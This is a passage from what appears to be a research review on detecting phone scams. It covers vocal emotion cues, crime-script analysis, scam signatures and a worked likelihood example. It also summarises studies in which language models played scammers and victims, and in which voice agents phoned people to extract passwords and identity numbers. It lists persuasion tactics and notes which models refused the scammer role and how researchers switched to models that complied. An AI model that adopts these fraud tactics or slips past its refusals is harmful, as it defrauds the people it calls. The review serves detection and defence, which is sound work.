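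One clip in the study may show a scammer losing his composure, but the evidence is very thin. When a victim became suspicious, the scammer, who was posing as a prosecutor, laughed and asked what he had said to cause it. His voice was quieter and less steady than in his other clips, which the researchers attribute to fear of exposure. They also write that he slowed down, but according to their table he spoke more slowly in the next clip.

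Pitch and loudness are ambiguous measures of emotion. According to research summarised in *Effects of mild-to-moderate sensorineural hearing loss and signal amplification*, anger, happiness, fear and surprise all tend to make speech louder and higher-pitched, while sadness makes it quieter and lower-pitched. A detector that used only these two measures could confuse a cheerful greeting with a threat.

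Several systems use sound to detect scams without measuring emotion. *Voice Phishing Detection with Acoustic Voice Feature*, an undated project page, reports over 97% accuracy on pieces of 723 real Korean scam calls mixed with normal conversation. The pieces lasted half a second to two seconds, which leaves little time for emotion to develop. The model may have picked up differences in how the two sets of calls were recorded. *A Multimodal Voice Phishing Detection System Integrating Text and Audio Analysis* (2025) describes a system that classifies the words and uses the sound only to check whether the voice is synthetic.

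*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 English conversations voiced by speech software, half of them scams. Given one scam and one honest conversation at random, its detector ranked the scam as more suspicious 99.5% of the time. The detector worked from sound alone, with no human scammer's anger or nervousness to pick up. But speech sounds also carry information about the words, so it may have recognised the vocabulary of a scam rather than its tone.

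### Pressure markers in a synthetic voice

Markers in the words are the most likely to carry over to an AI caller, because a synthetic voice can deliver a threat, a deadline, a demand for secrecy or a false claim of authority as easily as a person can. It may also be just as effective. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, an experiment with 4,100 participants, the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other factor, whether or not people thought the caller was human.

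Synthetic voices can also reproduce some emotional sounds. The listening test by Bhatti and colleagues included urgent and calm versions of its synthetic voices. Bae (2026) reported in *Sob sob, Mom, a drunk person hit me* that South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service had warned parents in February 2026 about fake kidnapping calls that use AI-generated crying. A detector of vocal emotion might pick up the crying, but that wouldn't show the call was fake, because a child in real trouble would cry too.

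Warmth is audible, but it is similarly weak evidence of fraud, even if a synthetic voice reproduces a scammer's warmth exactly. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy* used 14 vocal features to separate high from low empathy in short segments of 57 calls to a mental health helpline, with 75% accuracy. The people who sounded warm in those calls were honest counsellors.

Other markers seem to depend on a human caller. Two of the topics Wood and colleagues found consist largely of annoyance, one at communication breakdowns and the other at having to repeat computer instructions. Baiters waste time on purpose, so their recordings probably contain more of this irritation than calls to real victims do. A language model does not get tired or lose money when a call drags on. It could produce angry replies if instructed to, but there is no reason to expect those replies to grow angrier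 when the victim stalls, as a human scammer's do.

Talking over the victim may also disappear, at least with agents that wait for the other person to stop speaking. Nervousness may disappear too. *LegalEye*, a study of lie detection in court, cites the view that the voice is a "leaky channel" that liars find harder to control than their faces. Speech software can produce an unsteady voice, but the unsteadiness would not come from fear of being caught.

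A detector trained on the anger in scam-baiting recordings could therefore miss a polite AI caller who makes the same threats. Relying on what the caller threatens, forbids and demands would be safer.

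## Which steps a fraud needs and which are habit

An AI caller has to make the demand, even if it never loses its temper as a human scammer might. If other parts of the usual sequence are equally hard to drop, a voice agent with no script would still go through recognisable stages. Crime script analysis can help identify the parts a fraud needs.

Derek Cornish introduced the method in 1994 in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science, where it meant people's knowledge of everyday routines. A favourite example was a restaurant meal: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay and leave. Early events in a script cause later ones, or at least make them possible. Cornish wanted similar outlines of crimes so that people trying to prevent them could find more points at which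 to intervene.

A crime script in this sense is an analyst's outline of the steps in a crime. The offender may never have seen one, and even an improvised fraud has steps that an analyst can write down.

The order of steps in a restaurant is also partly necessary and partly customary. A diner orders before eating because the kitchen has to know what to cook. Paying after the meal is only a convention, and fast-food restaurants reverse it. Someone who had only watched traditional restaurants could easily mistake the convention for a necessity. Anyone who studies only recordings of human scammers could make the same mistake about the steps of a fraud.

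Cornish thought of crime scripts as flexible. Unlike a restaurant customer, a criminal usually faces people who would stop him if they understood what he was doing. Experienced offenders therefore learn shortcuts, and they may reorder or skip scenes. One of Cornish's examples is a car-theft business with five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If the thieves know two ways to carry out each scene, they have 2⁵ = 32 routes to the same result. All 32 begin with the theft, because the thieves must have a car before they can disguise it. Methods can therefore vary a great deal while the order of scenes stays fairly stable.

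Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, criticised the psychological idea behind the method as unclear and too narrow for the research that now relies on it. This criticism matters less for voice agents, because the argument about them concerns what the fraud requires and would hold regardless of how the caller thinks.

### What the caller has to do

For a phone call, the argument goes like this:

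1. A fraud needs a pretext (who is calling and why), a reason for the victim to act, and a request.
2. The request seldom works before the pretext.
3. Any caller who wants the money faces these constraints, so some of the order survives a change from human to AI.

The request is the step a fraud most clearly needs, but it can be small. Jeong, Nanda and Thomas (2025), in *Cyber crime and real-world crime are converging in a dangerous new way*, describe a scam in which the caller already knows the victim's name, bank and credit card number. The caller mentions unusual activity on the account and asks only for a one-time passcode, supposedly to verify the victim's identity. The money is gone moments after the victim reads it out. The caller never asks for money, and reading out a code feels like an ordinary security check.

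Demands for money are also rare in the model-written calls that Lee and colleagues labelled. Only 6.4% contain one, so a detector that treated a demand for money as the essential step would miss most of the calls.

A pretext is almost as hard to avoid, but the caller doesn't have to speak it. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, a study with ten phone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university, found that a false caller ID made people significantly more likely to reveal their social security numbers. So the victim may get part of the pretext from the phone's screen before anyone speaks, as some victims of support scams get theirs from a fake virus alert.

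The reason to act is the least distinct of the three. In a fake kidnapping, the news that someone has taken the victim's child is both the pretext and the reason to act, and the demand can follow immediately. This is probably why the kidnapping calls in Lee and colleagues' collection mostly skip information gathering. Since a language model wrote those calls, they are some evidence that a model will skip a stage when the story doesn't need it. But the model wrote both sides of the conversation, so it never had to persuade anyone.

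The claim about order is plausible, but none of these studies measured how often a request works without a pretext. A stranger who opens by asking for a password will usually be asked who he is, and then has to supply a pretext anyway. The fraud needs the pretext before the victim complies, but not necessarily before the request. The social security scammer asked for the victim's number before describing any charges, but he had already given a pretext by naming the office he claimed to work for.

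Even the stricter condition, that the pretext must come before the request, rules out only three of the six possible orders of pretext, reason and request. The caller may still give the reason first, last or in between. The argument therefore predicts much less than the sequence of greeting, problem, instructions and payment that researchers found in recordings.

A voice agent might also need the pretext less than a person does, because a low success rate may matter less when software makes the calls. Someone who makes calls for a living can't earn enough from an approach that works once in ten thousand calls, but the same approach might be profitable if software can make the calls cheaply.

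A bigger weakness is that honest callers also have to explain themselves before they ask for anything. Apart from the content of the request, the steps most likely to remain when the caller changes are therefore also found in ordinary business calls.

### The habits of call centres

Other steps in human scam calls come from the way fraudsters organise their work. *Voice phishing fraud and its modus operandi* (Choi, Lee and Chun, 2017) presents the first crime script of voice phishing, based on 182 case files and 229 web posts from South Korea and interviews with 20 detectives. The offenders recruit telemarketers and write scripts before the calls, then withdraw and wire the money afterwards. The Asia Business Daily's *Damage from January to August Nearly Matches Last Year's Total* describes a similar division of labour, in which a manager trains the employees, a call centre rings the victims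 and a collector picks up the cash.

A written script suits such a group because it lets new recruits start work quickly. A voice agent needs no such training, and it is unlikely to mention an abandoned car in Texas unless an operator puts the story in its instructions. Stock details like this are strong evidence of fraud for as long as scammers use them, because honest callers have no use for them, but they are also the easiest part of the call to change.

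The transfer to a senior colleague is harder to classify. Wood and colleagues thought it brings in a more experienced scammer, which an AI caller doesn't need because the same model can handle the whole call. But the AI might still fake a transfer to sound more authoritative.

One way to tell needed steps from habitual ones is to see which steps scammers skip when they can. Tzani, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Profiling HMRC and IRS Scammers by Utilising Trolling Videos*, applied crime script analysis to videos of people baiting callers who posed as British or American tax officials. The steps seemed to vary with the scammer's experience and the victim's gullibility. If a scammer can skip a step with a trusting victim and still get the money, the fraud doesn't strictly need that step. But baiters don't intend to pay, so their videos are poor evidence of which shortened calls would have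 succeeded.

How often a step occurs also doesn't show whether the fraud needs it. *SCRIPTMIND* draws on 571 South Korean calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors. In its five stages, the scammer introduces a fake case, explains the victim's alleged involvement, sets up a recorded investigation, asks for financial information and gives notice of a summons. To separate scripted behaviour from improvisation, the researchers compared how often one intention followed another with how often this would happen by chance.

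A strong link shows that the scammers were consistent, which could be because the fraud requires the step or because they all had the same training. The recorded investigation looks like a habit tied to this story, since a fake bank employee would have little use for it.

A caller with a script sometimes has to depart from it. The Swiss cyber security centre NCSC points out in a report on phone fraud that a call lets fraudsters react immediately to a victim's doubts. A language model can do the same, so human and AI callers will probably both repeat some steps and improvise others.

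### Scam signatures

If wording and order can both change, a detector might work better by looking for the statements a scam needs. In *Detecting Telephone-based Social Engineering Attacks using Scam Signatures*, Derakhshan, Harris and Behzadi (2021) define a scam signature as a set of utterances that together achieve the scammer's goal and are unique to one type of scam. They compare it to the signatures antivirus software uses to recognise malicious programs.

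Their tool converts every utterance into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that utterances with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each vector in the signature, it finds the closest match anywhere in the call. It then averages those matches:

score = [max(u · v₁) + max(u · v₂) + … + max(u · vₙ)] ÷ n

Here v₁ to vₙ are the signature's vectors, and u is the vector for each utterance in the call in turn. The product u · v is higher when the utterance is closer in meaning to what v represents. If the best-matching signature scores above a threshold, the tool classifies the call as that type of scam.

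The score would be the same if the utterances came in reverse order. That is an advantage if a fraud needs only a few of its steps to happen in a particular order. But the formula also doesn't account for who is speaking, so a woman telling her sister about yesterday's scam call might set off the alarm.

The signatures fit the definition only loosely. The researchers assembled five by hand from sentences in published examples. Only one includes a question about whether the victim has the money. Another consists of a threat to suspend the victim's social security number and a mention of suspicious information, with no request.

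The researchers also produced signatures automatically, by grouping similar utterances from example scams and averaging each group. This finds whatever the examples have in common, which could just as easily be a stock phrase as a necessary step. For three of the five scam types, the shortest example was a single line, so their rule for the number of groups produced a signature with only one vector instead of a set of statements.

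In the test, the automatic signatures caught 25 of 35 scams and wrongly flagged none of 110 honest conversations. The handmade ones caught 24 and wrongly flagged three. But the scams were texts that 15 graduate students wrote from five prompts, and the honest conversations were everyday ones, not calls from banks or the police. A threat of legal proceedings would stand out in almost any everyday conversation. The test shows that a few typical statements can distinguish a scam from everyday conversation, which is much easier than distinguishing it from a real official's call.

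### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers to show how much a stage sequence could add, and when it would add nothing. It lists the chance that one stage leads to the next in scams and in ordinary calls, and the last column divides the chance in scams by the chance in ordinary calls.

| Move | Scams | Ordinary calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting to problem | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
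| Problem to instructions | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to request | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Instructions to end of call | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

For a call that goes through all four stages, the two models give these probabilities:

scam: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

ordinary: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0045

The full sequence is about 75 times more likely under the scam model, which is strong evidence of fraud. The odds of fraud are still lower than 75 to 1, because honest calls are far more common than fraudulent ones.

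If the call ends after the instructions, the result is very different:

scam: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056

ordinary: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054

The ratio is now about 1, so the sequence is not evidence for or against fraud. In an honest call that follows this sequence, a bank employee tells a customer that someone has copied her card, asks her to cut it up and says goodbye. A scammer can tell her the same story but ask her to hand the card to a courier, and software might count that request as just another instruction.

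Frauds that finish outside the call can be very common. In Seoul, victims handed over money in person in 9,475 of 12,272 telecommunications fraud cases (77%) between late February and late September 2021, according to police figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Brazen Voice Phishing Scammer... Started Losing Money on the Spot*. The callers presumably still had to tell victims to withdraw the cash and meet someone, so the calls may well have contained a request. But a detector built to recognise requests for bank transfers and passwords could misclassify that request as an instruction, which in the invented example reduces the ratio from 75 to 1.

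Most of the evidence also comes late in the call. The ratio is only about 6 after the greeting, problem and instructions, and the request then multiplies it by 12.

The result depends heavily on which calls count as ordinary. Calls from bank fraud departments might include the first two moves as often as scams do. With the other numbers unchanged, the full sequence would then have a ratio of 12, and the call that ended after the instructions would have a ratio of one sixth. That call would therefore count as evidence that the caller was honest, even if the fraud was completed elsewhere.

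### Frauds spread over several calls or channels

A fraud can also begin before the call. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* describes a phishing group that first sent victims emails that seemed to come from their banks. Some emails asked for information and others linked to a false website. Then someone posing as a bank employee phoned and said that a new security measure required the victim to share a unique code. The group used the code to move money out of the victim's account.

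That call needs only a greeting, a short pretext and a request. The victim has already entered the other details on a screen, and a detector that analyses only the call has no record of this. The same problem would arise with the scam Jeong and colleagues describe, because the caller has the card number before the conversation starts.

A later study in the same review divides a phishing operation into ten steps, from forming the group to spending the money. About halfway through, offenders usually phone to get the code, but some get the victim's bank card instead and withdraw cash with it. The review suggests that a step is a good target for prevention if offenders have only one way to complete it, so the call is a doubtful target.

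Splitting a fraud over two calls weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a scammer explains the problem and gives instructions on Monday, then calls back on Tuesday to ask for the payment. With the invented numbers, Monday's call has a ratio of about 1. The victim already knows the rest by Tuesday, so that call can go straight from the greeting to the request and may resemble an honest bill reminder.

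Software that linked the two calls could treat them as one sequence and recover the ratio of 75. But the second call may come from another number, and some of the instructions may arrive by text message. The fraud still includes every step it needs, but no single recording contains them all.

These limits are the same for human and AI callers because they depend on which steps take place in the call. A person and a voice agent may also divide a fraud between them. Cornish noted that different people often carry out different scenes of a complex crime, and a voice agent could, for example, make the first call and leave the payment to a person. A stage model of complete calls, whether by humans or by AI agents, would then fit neither caller's part well.

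## Scam conversations simulated between language models

Researchers can have a language model play the scammer without endangering anyone if another model plays the target. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, generated 18,648 such text dialogues in English and Chinese. They used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, and had each model play both roles against every model in the set, including itself. The dialogues cover ten kinds of fraud in nearly equal numbers, including romance scams, paid online tasks, and fake investments, loans, deliveries and police investigations.

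A dialogue could last at most ten turns, each consisting of a remark by the scammer and a reply. The refund scammers in the baiting calls typically used around six remarks per stage. At that pace, ten turns would not cover two stages, so the models had to compress the fraud or leave it unfinished.

The scammer model reported how each dialogue ended, and two people checked its report against the text.

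| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud completed | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Target recognised the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Unresolved | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| Error | 28.4% | 20.7% |

A dialogue could count as a completed fraud even if the target only promised to send money. In the one successful dialogue that the paper reproduces, the target says it will open an account and make a small test deposit later. The unresolved dialogues averaged more than nine turns, so most probably reached the turn limit, and some might have ended differently with more turns. Most errors occurred when a model's safety rules stopped the role-play.

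Success also depended heavily on which models played the scammer and the target. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 14.5% of its frauds as the scammer, while Qwen-Max completed 0.4%. When Claude was the target, 1.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 16.5% for Qwen-Max. Yuan and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as estimates of how well scams work in reality.

### Ten families of tactics

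Like Wood and colleagues, the researchers used a topic model to find the scammers' tactics. They then assigned its topics to ten "strategy families". The table gives the share of dialogues in each family and the family's nearest equivalent in the human calls.

| Family | Chinese | English | Nearest equivalent in human calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the target to another channel | 81% | 84% | Dictated web addresses, remote-control software |
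| False credentials | 78% | 84% | Badge numbers, expert titles |
| Urgency | 51% | 78% | Solutions available only at once |
| Requests for information | 49% | 45% | Questions about identity |
| Favours and small rewards | 45% | 56% | Offers of help |
| Disguised payments | 38% | 49% | The payment stage |
| Escalating commitment | 37% | 40% | A series of small tasks |
| Threat of loss | 24% | 32% | Legal charges, hacked accounts |
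| Institutional authority | 23% | 18% | Posing as an officer |
| Rapport | 17% | 20% | Casual chat |

Every family has some equivalent, but only three resemble stages: requests for information, disguised payments and the move to another channel. The other seven are forms of pressure or persuasion that could occur at any point. No family corresponds to the greeting or the explanation of the problem, so the list could not reproduce the usual human sequence even if the researchers had ordered it.

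Raised risk is less common in the simulated dialogues than we would expect from the human recordings. Criminal charges and hackers are central to the American social security and support scams, but at most a third of the simulated dialogues belong to the category for threats of loss. This is probably partly due to the choice of frauds, since a fake investment or a paid task begins with an offer and doesn't need a problem.

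The percentages are also indirect. The program gave each dialogue one topic, and the dialogue then counted towards every family the researchers had linked to that topic. So the 78% for urgency is the share of English dialogues whose topic the researchers had linked to urgency. Nobody checked each dialogue for a deadline, and linking one large topic to different families could change several percentages at once.

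The gap between 78% and 51% is hard to interpret because the researchers modelled the two languages separately, so the topics differ, and the mix of scammers probably differs too. The table probably leaves out dialogues that ended in an error, since its total of 13,930 is about the number that remain without them, and some models failed far more often in one language. With GLM-4.6 as the scammer, 53% of the Chinese dialogues ended in an error, compared with 4% of the English ones. For Grok 4 the figures were 51% and 12%. The scammers may have used urgency more often in English, or the Chinese sample may include fewer dialogues from the models that use it most.

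### How much structure the models supplied

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the dialogues align with established social engineering structures, and that models can reproduce known patterns of persuasion. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that a model told to carry out a known fraud can keep it going for several turns with familiar tactics.

Much of the simulated scams' familiarity came from the models' instructions. The researchers based the ten frauds on case descriptions published by China's Ministry of Public Security, which also describe how such conversations usually go. They rewrote this material as fiction and gave each fraud its own instructions to capture its usual pattern. The paper reproduces the instructions for a fake customer service agent, which call for official-sounding claims, a move to a private messaging app and pressure from a deadline. These are the three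 most common families in the table. The instructions also forbid threats, which may help explain why threats of loss are rare.

The comparison with earlier research is also partly circular. When the researchers grouped topics into families, they checked that each family matched a persuasion strategy already documented in the literature, which made them less likely to list an unfamiliar tactic.

The paper does not measure the order of stages. According to its appendix, the researchers combined everything the scammer wrote in a dialogue into one document before running the topic model. A scammer who asked for a code and then explained why would produce nearly the same document as one who explained first. The main text describes the analysis as if it used separate remarks, but the table of families assigns one topic to each dialogue, which fits the appendix.

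The paper does include an analysis of "transitions", which sounds like the move from one stage to the next in a hidden Markov model. It estimates

P(defence in the target's reply | tactic in the scammer's remark)

while a stage sequence would require

P(tactic in the scammer's next remark | tactic in this remark)

Even the estimate for replies may not capture which defence followed which tactic. For the Chinese dialogues, the paper counts about 750,000 pairs of tactic and defence in only some 48,000 exchanges. That is roughly 16 pairs per exchange, as if a typical remark combined four tactics and met with four defences. A whole dialogue has about four labels on each side, so the researchers may have given every exchange all the labels of its dialogue. In that case, the figures mainly show which tactics and defences occur in the same conversation.

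The stages of the scam do not follow a tidy order in the successful dialogue in the appendix. Grok 4 plays an investment analyst and opens each of its first five remarks with a hello. It introduces itself again in the second remark, suggests a test investment in the third, and then keeps answering questions about safety before sending a link in the sixth. Software that treated every hello as the start of a call would misread this dialogue. One dialogue is not evidence of a pattern in the other 18,647, but they could be checked for this kind of repetition, which a human scammer would probably avoid.

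### Steps that leave the conversation

Over 80% of the dialogues in both languages belong to the family of tactics that move the target to another channel, usually a private one that no platform monitors. The instructions probably inflate this figure, but the tactic matters because the decisive step may happen where a detector has no access, as in frauds that combine calls with emails or websites.

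The Chinese calls that Lee and colleagues labelled show the same tendency. They classed 11,133 of the scammers' remarks as gathering information. In 56% of these, the scammer directs the victim to a malicious app or a fake website, and in 42% the scammer asks outright for personal or financial details. In one example, a fake shop assistant offers a coupon for downloading an app through a link. The scammer asks for a small payment two remarks later, when the app may already be on the victim's phone.

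A phone call can continue while the victim uses another channel, whereas a text chat stops when it moves to another app. The human support scammers stayed on the line to dictate web addresses and explain where to click, so their calls contain the instructions even though the victim types the details elsewhere. We therefore can't use Yuan and colleagues' figure to estimate how often an AI caller would move the decisive step somewhere a detector can't monitor.

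The instruction to move the conversation elsewhere could itself be a warning sign. Honest companies also refer customers to apps and websites, but a bank is unlikely to ask a customer to continue in a private chat.

### Simulated scammers compared with human ones

*Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) made the most direct comparison with human scammers. It compared 3,200 simulated text dialogues, covering the same four scams that Wood and colleagues had studied, with 338 transcripts of scam-baiting calls. DeepSeek and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, played the scammers.

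The simulated scammers were often more likely than human scammers to ask for financial information. When Mixtral played the scammer, it asked in 91% to 100% of the support dialogues, depending on which model played the victim. Human support scammers asked in 54% of their calls. In social security scams, Mixtral asked in 70% to 90% of the dialogues, compared with 39% of calls for the humans.

The difference may be partly an artefact, because many of the baiting transcripts stop before the later stages, which lowers the human figure. Most of the simulated percentages are also multiples of ten, so they seem to come from small samples, perhaps ten dialogues per combination instead of the hundred that the researchers generated.

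Basta and colleagues write that DeepSeek's escalation, from technical authority through growing threats to a demand for urgent action, mirrors the human calls. But their instructions had already given the scammer a sequence of tactics for each scam, drawn from the baiting calls. In a support scam, the scammer was to establish a problem, propose a solution and then get the victim to comply. The dialogues therefore show that the models could follow the order of tactics in human calls when given it. The published comparison counts how many dialogues contain each tactic and doesn't measure when it occurs.

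*Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) describes a later simulation in which the scammer model chose the order of its tactics. The model posed as a bank official and tried to get payment card details from a model playing a target, which was trying to waste the scammer's time. Before each remark, the scammer model chose one of ten listed tactics, taking into account how well each had worked in earlier games. The researchers ran 100 dialogues with each of three models, and in each dialogue the same model played both sides.

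| Scammer model | Most frequent tactics | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reassurance (64%), technical jargon (25%) | 1% |
| Mixtral | Reassurance (60%), authority (30%) | 2% |
| GPT-4 | Persistence (39%), reassurance (22%) | 19% |

These figures are a problem for any detector that depends on particular pressure markers. All three models had the same role, goal and list of tactics, yet GPT-4 chose urgency more than ten times as often as Mixtral or DeepSeek. Mixtral and DeepSeek spent most of their remarks reassuring the target, which an honest bank employee might also do. Some of the difference may come from the opponents, since each model was adapting to a copy of itself. The study didn't analyse the order of the tactics, but its public dataset labels the tactic in every turn, so other researchers could do so.

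Lee and colleagues' labels come closest to measuring the order of stages in model-written calls. When the scammer demands money, the first demand comes late, as in the human calls. On average it is in the scammer's fourth remark, about 65% of the way through. But only about 5% of the calls that reach information gathering go on to a demand for money, so the full progression is rare. The calls also start after the initial contact, so there is no greeting to compare.

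Demands for money may be more common than these labels suggest. People relabelled a sample, and of the cases they labelled as demands for money, the models had labelled only 55% the same way and 31% as psychological pressure. A sequence built from the models' labels could therefore miss demands for money, the most important stage.

None of the simulated scammers described so far has an honest counterpart for comparison. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) simulated 900 text chats in which a supposed recruiter, journalist or funding agency tried to extract sensitive information. They also created 450 honest chats by removing the malicious goal from the same instructions. This is a good way to test whether the early stages of a fraud differ from honest business. However, the researchers labelled the tactics without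 analysing their order, and the chats resemble LinkedIn messages more than phone calls.

In the simulated conversations, scammers who were failing often repeated open requests for information. If AI callers do the same, a call could return to the request several times instead of moving through the stages once.

### Simulated victims

A person who becomes suspicious on a scam call can hang up to protect their money and time, which a model playing the victim has no need to do. Yuan and colleagues sorted the simulated targets' replies into families, one of which covers readiness to end the conversation. That family includes none of the 6,310 Chinese dialogues in the analysis and 1.8% of the English ones. The models more often asked for proof or insisted on official channels.

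In some simulations, the researchers partly decide how the victim will behave. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026) describes 3,201 generated scam dialogues with victims aged 65 to 85. Each victim model was given a target outcome, such as complying or rejecting the scammer, but didn't always follow it. Successful scams averaged 17 turns and quick rejections 4.5, but the instructions partly caused this difference.

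The outcome labels were also unreliable at first. An automatic check led to changes in 1,594 of them, almost half. The original software had counted a victim's excuse about not having a credit card to hand as compliance. The same mistake in a stage tracker would place a call in the payment stage while the victim was still resisting.

Kumarage and colleagues defend the realism of their simulated victims by comparing them with personality research. For example, agreeable victims gave in more often, as earlier studies would predict. But the researchers had described the victims' personalities in the instructions, and the model may have reproduced a stereotype of an agreeable person, so the match doesn't show that the conversations unfold as they would with people.

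Chats with human participants avoid this problem. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams, a model chatted with people over several days and followed a known scammer's playbook. On the fourth day, for instance, it pretended to be ill. This is better evidence that a model can sustain a planned deception with a person. However, the study used text messages, and a romance scammer can spread the stages over several days, while a phone scammer has less time.

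Text also removes most of what makes a call difficult, because neither model can interrupt, mishear a number or mistake an "uh-huh" for consent. The victims in Lochstampfor and Roy's simulated phone calls use an average of 46.5 words per turn, which would take almost 20 seconds to say at the speed of the human scammers in the baiting calls. Real callers and victims would probably interrupt long before then, breaking the stages into shorter, less orderly pieces.

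### Models that refuse the role

A model's refusal to play the scammer in one study is a poor guide to what the same company's models will do in another. Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused at the first turn, but GPT-4 played the scammer in *Game of Phones*. Lochstampfor and Roy switched from Claude to an open model because Claude's safeguards kept it from playing the part adequately, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the most successful scammers in Yuan and colleagues' simulation.

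Leaving out models that refuse makes the simulations less representative of language models in general, but this may matter less for predicting crime, because a fraudster would also need a model that complies. Partial refusals are harder to deal with. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Mixtral blanked out personal details and inserted its reasoning into the dialogue. The paper attributes the scammers' repetitiveness to ethical constraints from training. A missing or repeated stage in a simulated scam may therefore result from such constraints, and a model without them might produce a more orderly call.

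## Voice agents that called people, in experiments and in crime

A person on the phone can hesitate, offer to call back or hang up, which the victims in most simulations rarely do. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had a voice agent they named ViKing phone 240 people and try to get confidential information from them. They later published the study as *Sounds Vishy*. ViKing ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so its success rate is out of date, but the calls are still useful evidence of how a voice agent behaves when it has to persuade a person.

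The participants were paid volunteers who each played a secretary at a fictitious company. They had a page of invented company information, some public and some sensitive, and each received three calls in random order. In the two honest calls, a courier asked for details needed for a delivery, and another firm's representative asked about a possible partnership. In the third call, the agent posed as a partner company's chief executive, an IT support specialist or a member of the personnel department. It tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number.

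The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

| Instructions to the group | Disclosed sensitive information |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 (38%) |
| Fraudsters have already targeted the company by phone | 20 (33%) |

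In total, 124 participants (52%) gave the agent what it asked for. These percentages don't apply to real victims, because the participants had nothing of their own to lose and some may have thought that a good secretary answers a caller's questions. The decline from 77% to 33% is more reliable, since the groups differed mainly in their instructions.

### A persona and a goal, but no script

Each of ViKing's characters had a name, a purpose, a tone and a backstory, but no list of stages. The general instructions were to be brief, stay nice and deflect objections without insisting too much. The agent was to end the call once it had the information or the person seemed unwilling to help.

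Under these instructions, the agent shows little of the anger that Wood and colleagues found in scam-baiting recordings. Of the 116 participants who didn't give correct information, 61 refused outright and 48 put the agent off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. The agent hung up on people who stalled like this. A human scammer might have argued or threatened them, and a detector that relied on the caller's anger would have found nothing in these calls.

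Urgency carried over to voice agents better than anger did. ViKing's fake chief executive had an urgent tone and a success rate of 61%. Its IT specialist had a slightly urgent tone and a rate of 44%, and its personnel officer had a reassuring tone and a rate of 50%. But the chief executive was asking for a phone number, which people presumably guard less carefully than a password. ViKing also had technical trouble with passwords, so we can't tell from these rates whether urgency helped.

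The researchers chose the polite tone, which is not a property of the model. The paper also describes the persona of a stern federal officer who frightens people with talk of an investigation, although the experiment did not use it. A criminal could choose that tone as easily as a friendly one, so whether a caller makes threats doesn't indicate whether the caller is an AI or a human.

The participants also described how the calls made them feel. About 49% reported no emotional response, 30% a positive one and 21% a negative one. But they answered for all three calls together, two of which were honest, so these figures may understate the unease caused by the fraudulent call.

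After learning that the callers were machines, 197 of the 240 participants said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that number. If it is roughly right, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed information had suspected a machine (197 + 124 − 240 = 81), although some may have become suspicious only in a later call. Many people apparently answer a caller's questions even when they suspect it is a machine.

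### What the ViKing calls could show about stages

Figueiredo and colleagues read the conversations to find out whether the agent got the information and, if not, why. They did not divide the calls into stages or measure the order of the stages, so the study can't show whether an agent without a script follows the same sequence as human scammers.

The material would suit such an analysis unusually well, because the same agent made 240 fraudulent and 480 honest calls to the same people. The scam-baiting study lacked this comparison. The test would still be easy, because a courier asking for an address has little in common with an IT specialist asking for a password. Calls from a genuine IT department about a security update would be a much better control.

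The fraudulent calls were short, with a published average of 109 seconds, compared with about 186 for the honest calls. Successful fraudulent calls averaged 92 seconds. In half of all the calls, the agent's replies averaged more than 15 seconds each. At that length, a successful call could fit about six replies, while a scammer makes around 45 remarks in a typical baiting call.

The researchers found that longer calls were less likely to succeed, and suggest that a longer conversation gives the victim more chances to notice the fraud. That may be true, but the agent also had instructions to hang up as soon as it reached its goal, which made successful calls shorter.

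Several of ViKing's mistakes would cause errors in a stage model trained on human callers. In one call, ViKing introduced itself by the participant's name, and in another it asked for the participant's phone number instead of the chief executive's. Sometimes it read out an unfilled placeholder instead of the chief executive's name. When one participant asked whether it knew the name, it invented one, and the participant ended the call.

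ViKing also interrupted people, although it was designed to let them finish. It mistook pauses for the end of a turn, especially when someone was spelling out a password or reading a long number. This happened in 45 of the 720 calls, and the person had to repeat the information. A detector that counted interruptions and repeated requests as pressure would misread this technical fault, and would do the same with an honest agent.

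### Taking the money after the conversation

ViKing's task ended when it had the information. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could also use what it obtained. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could operate a web browser during the call. One of the researchers played a victim who believed everything, so the experiment measured whether the agent could carry out the steps of a scam, not whether it could persuade anyone.

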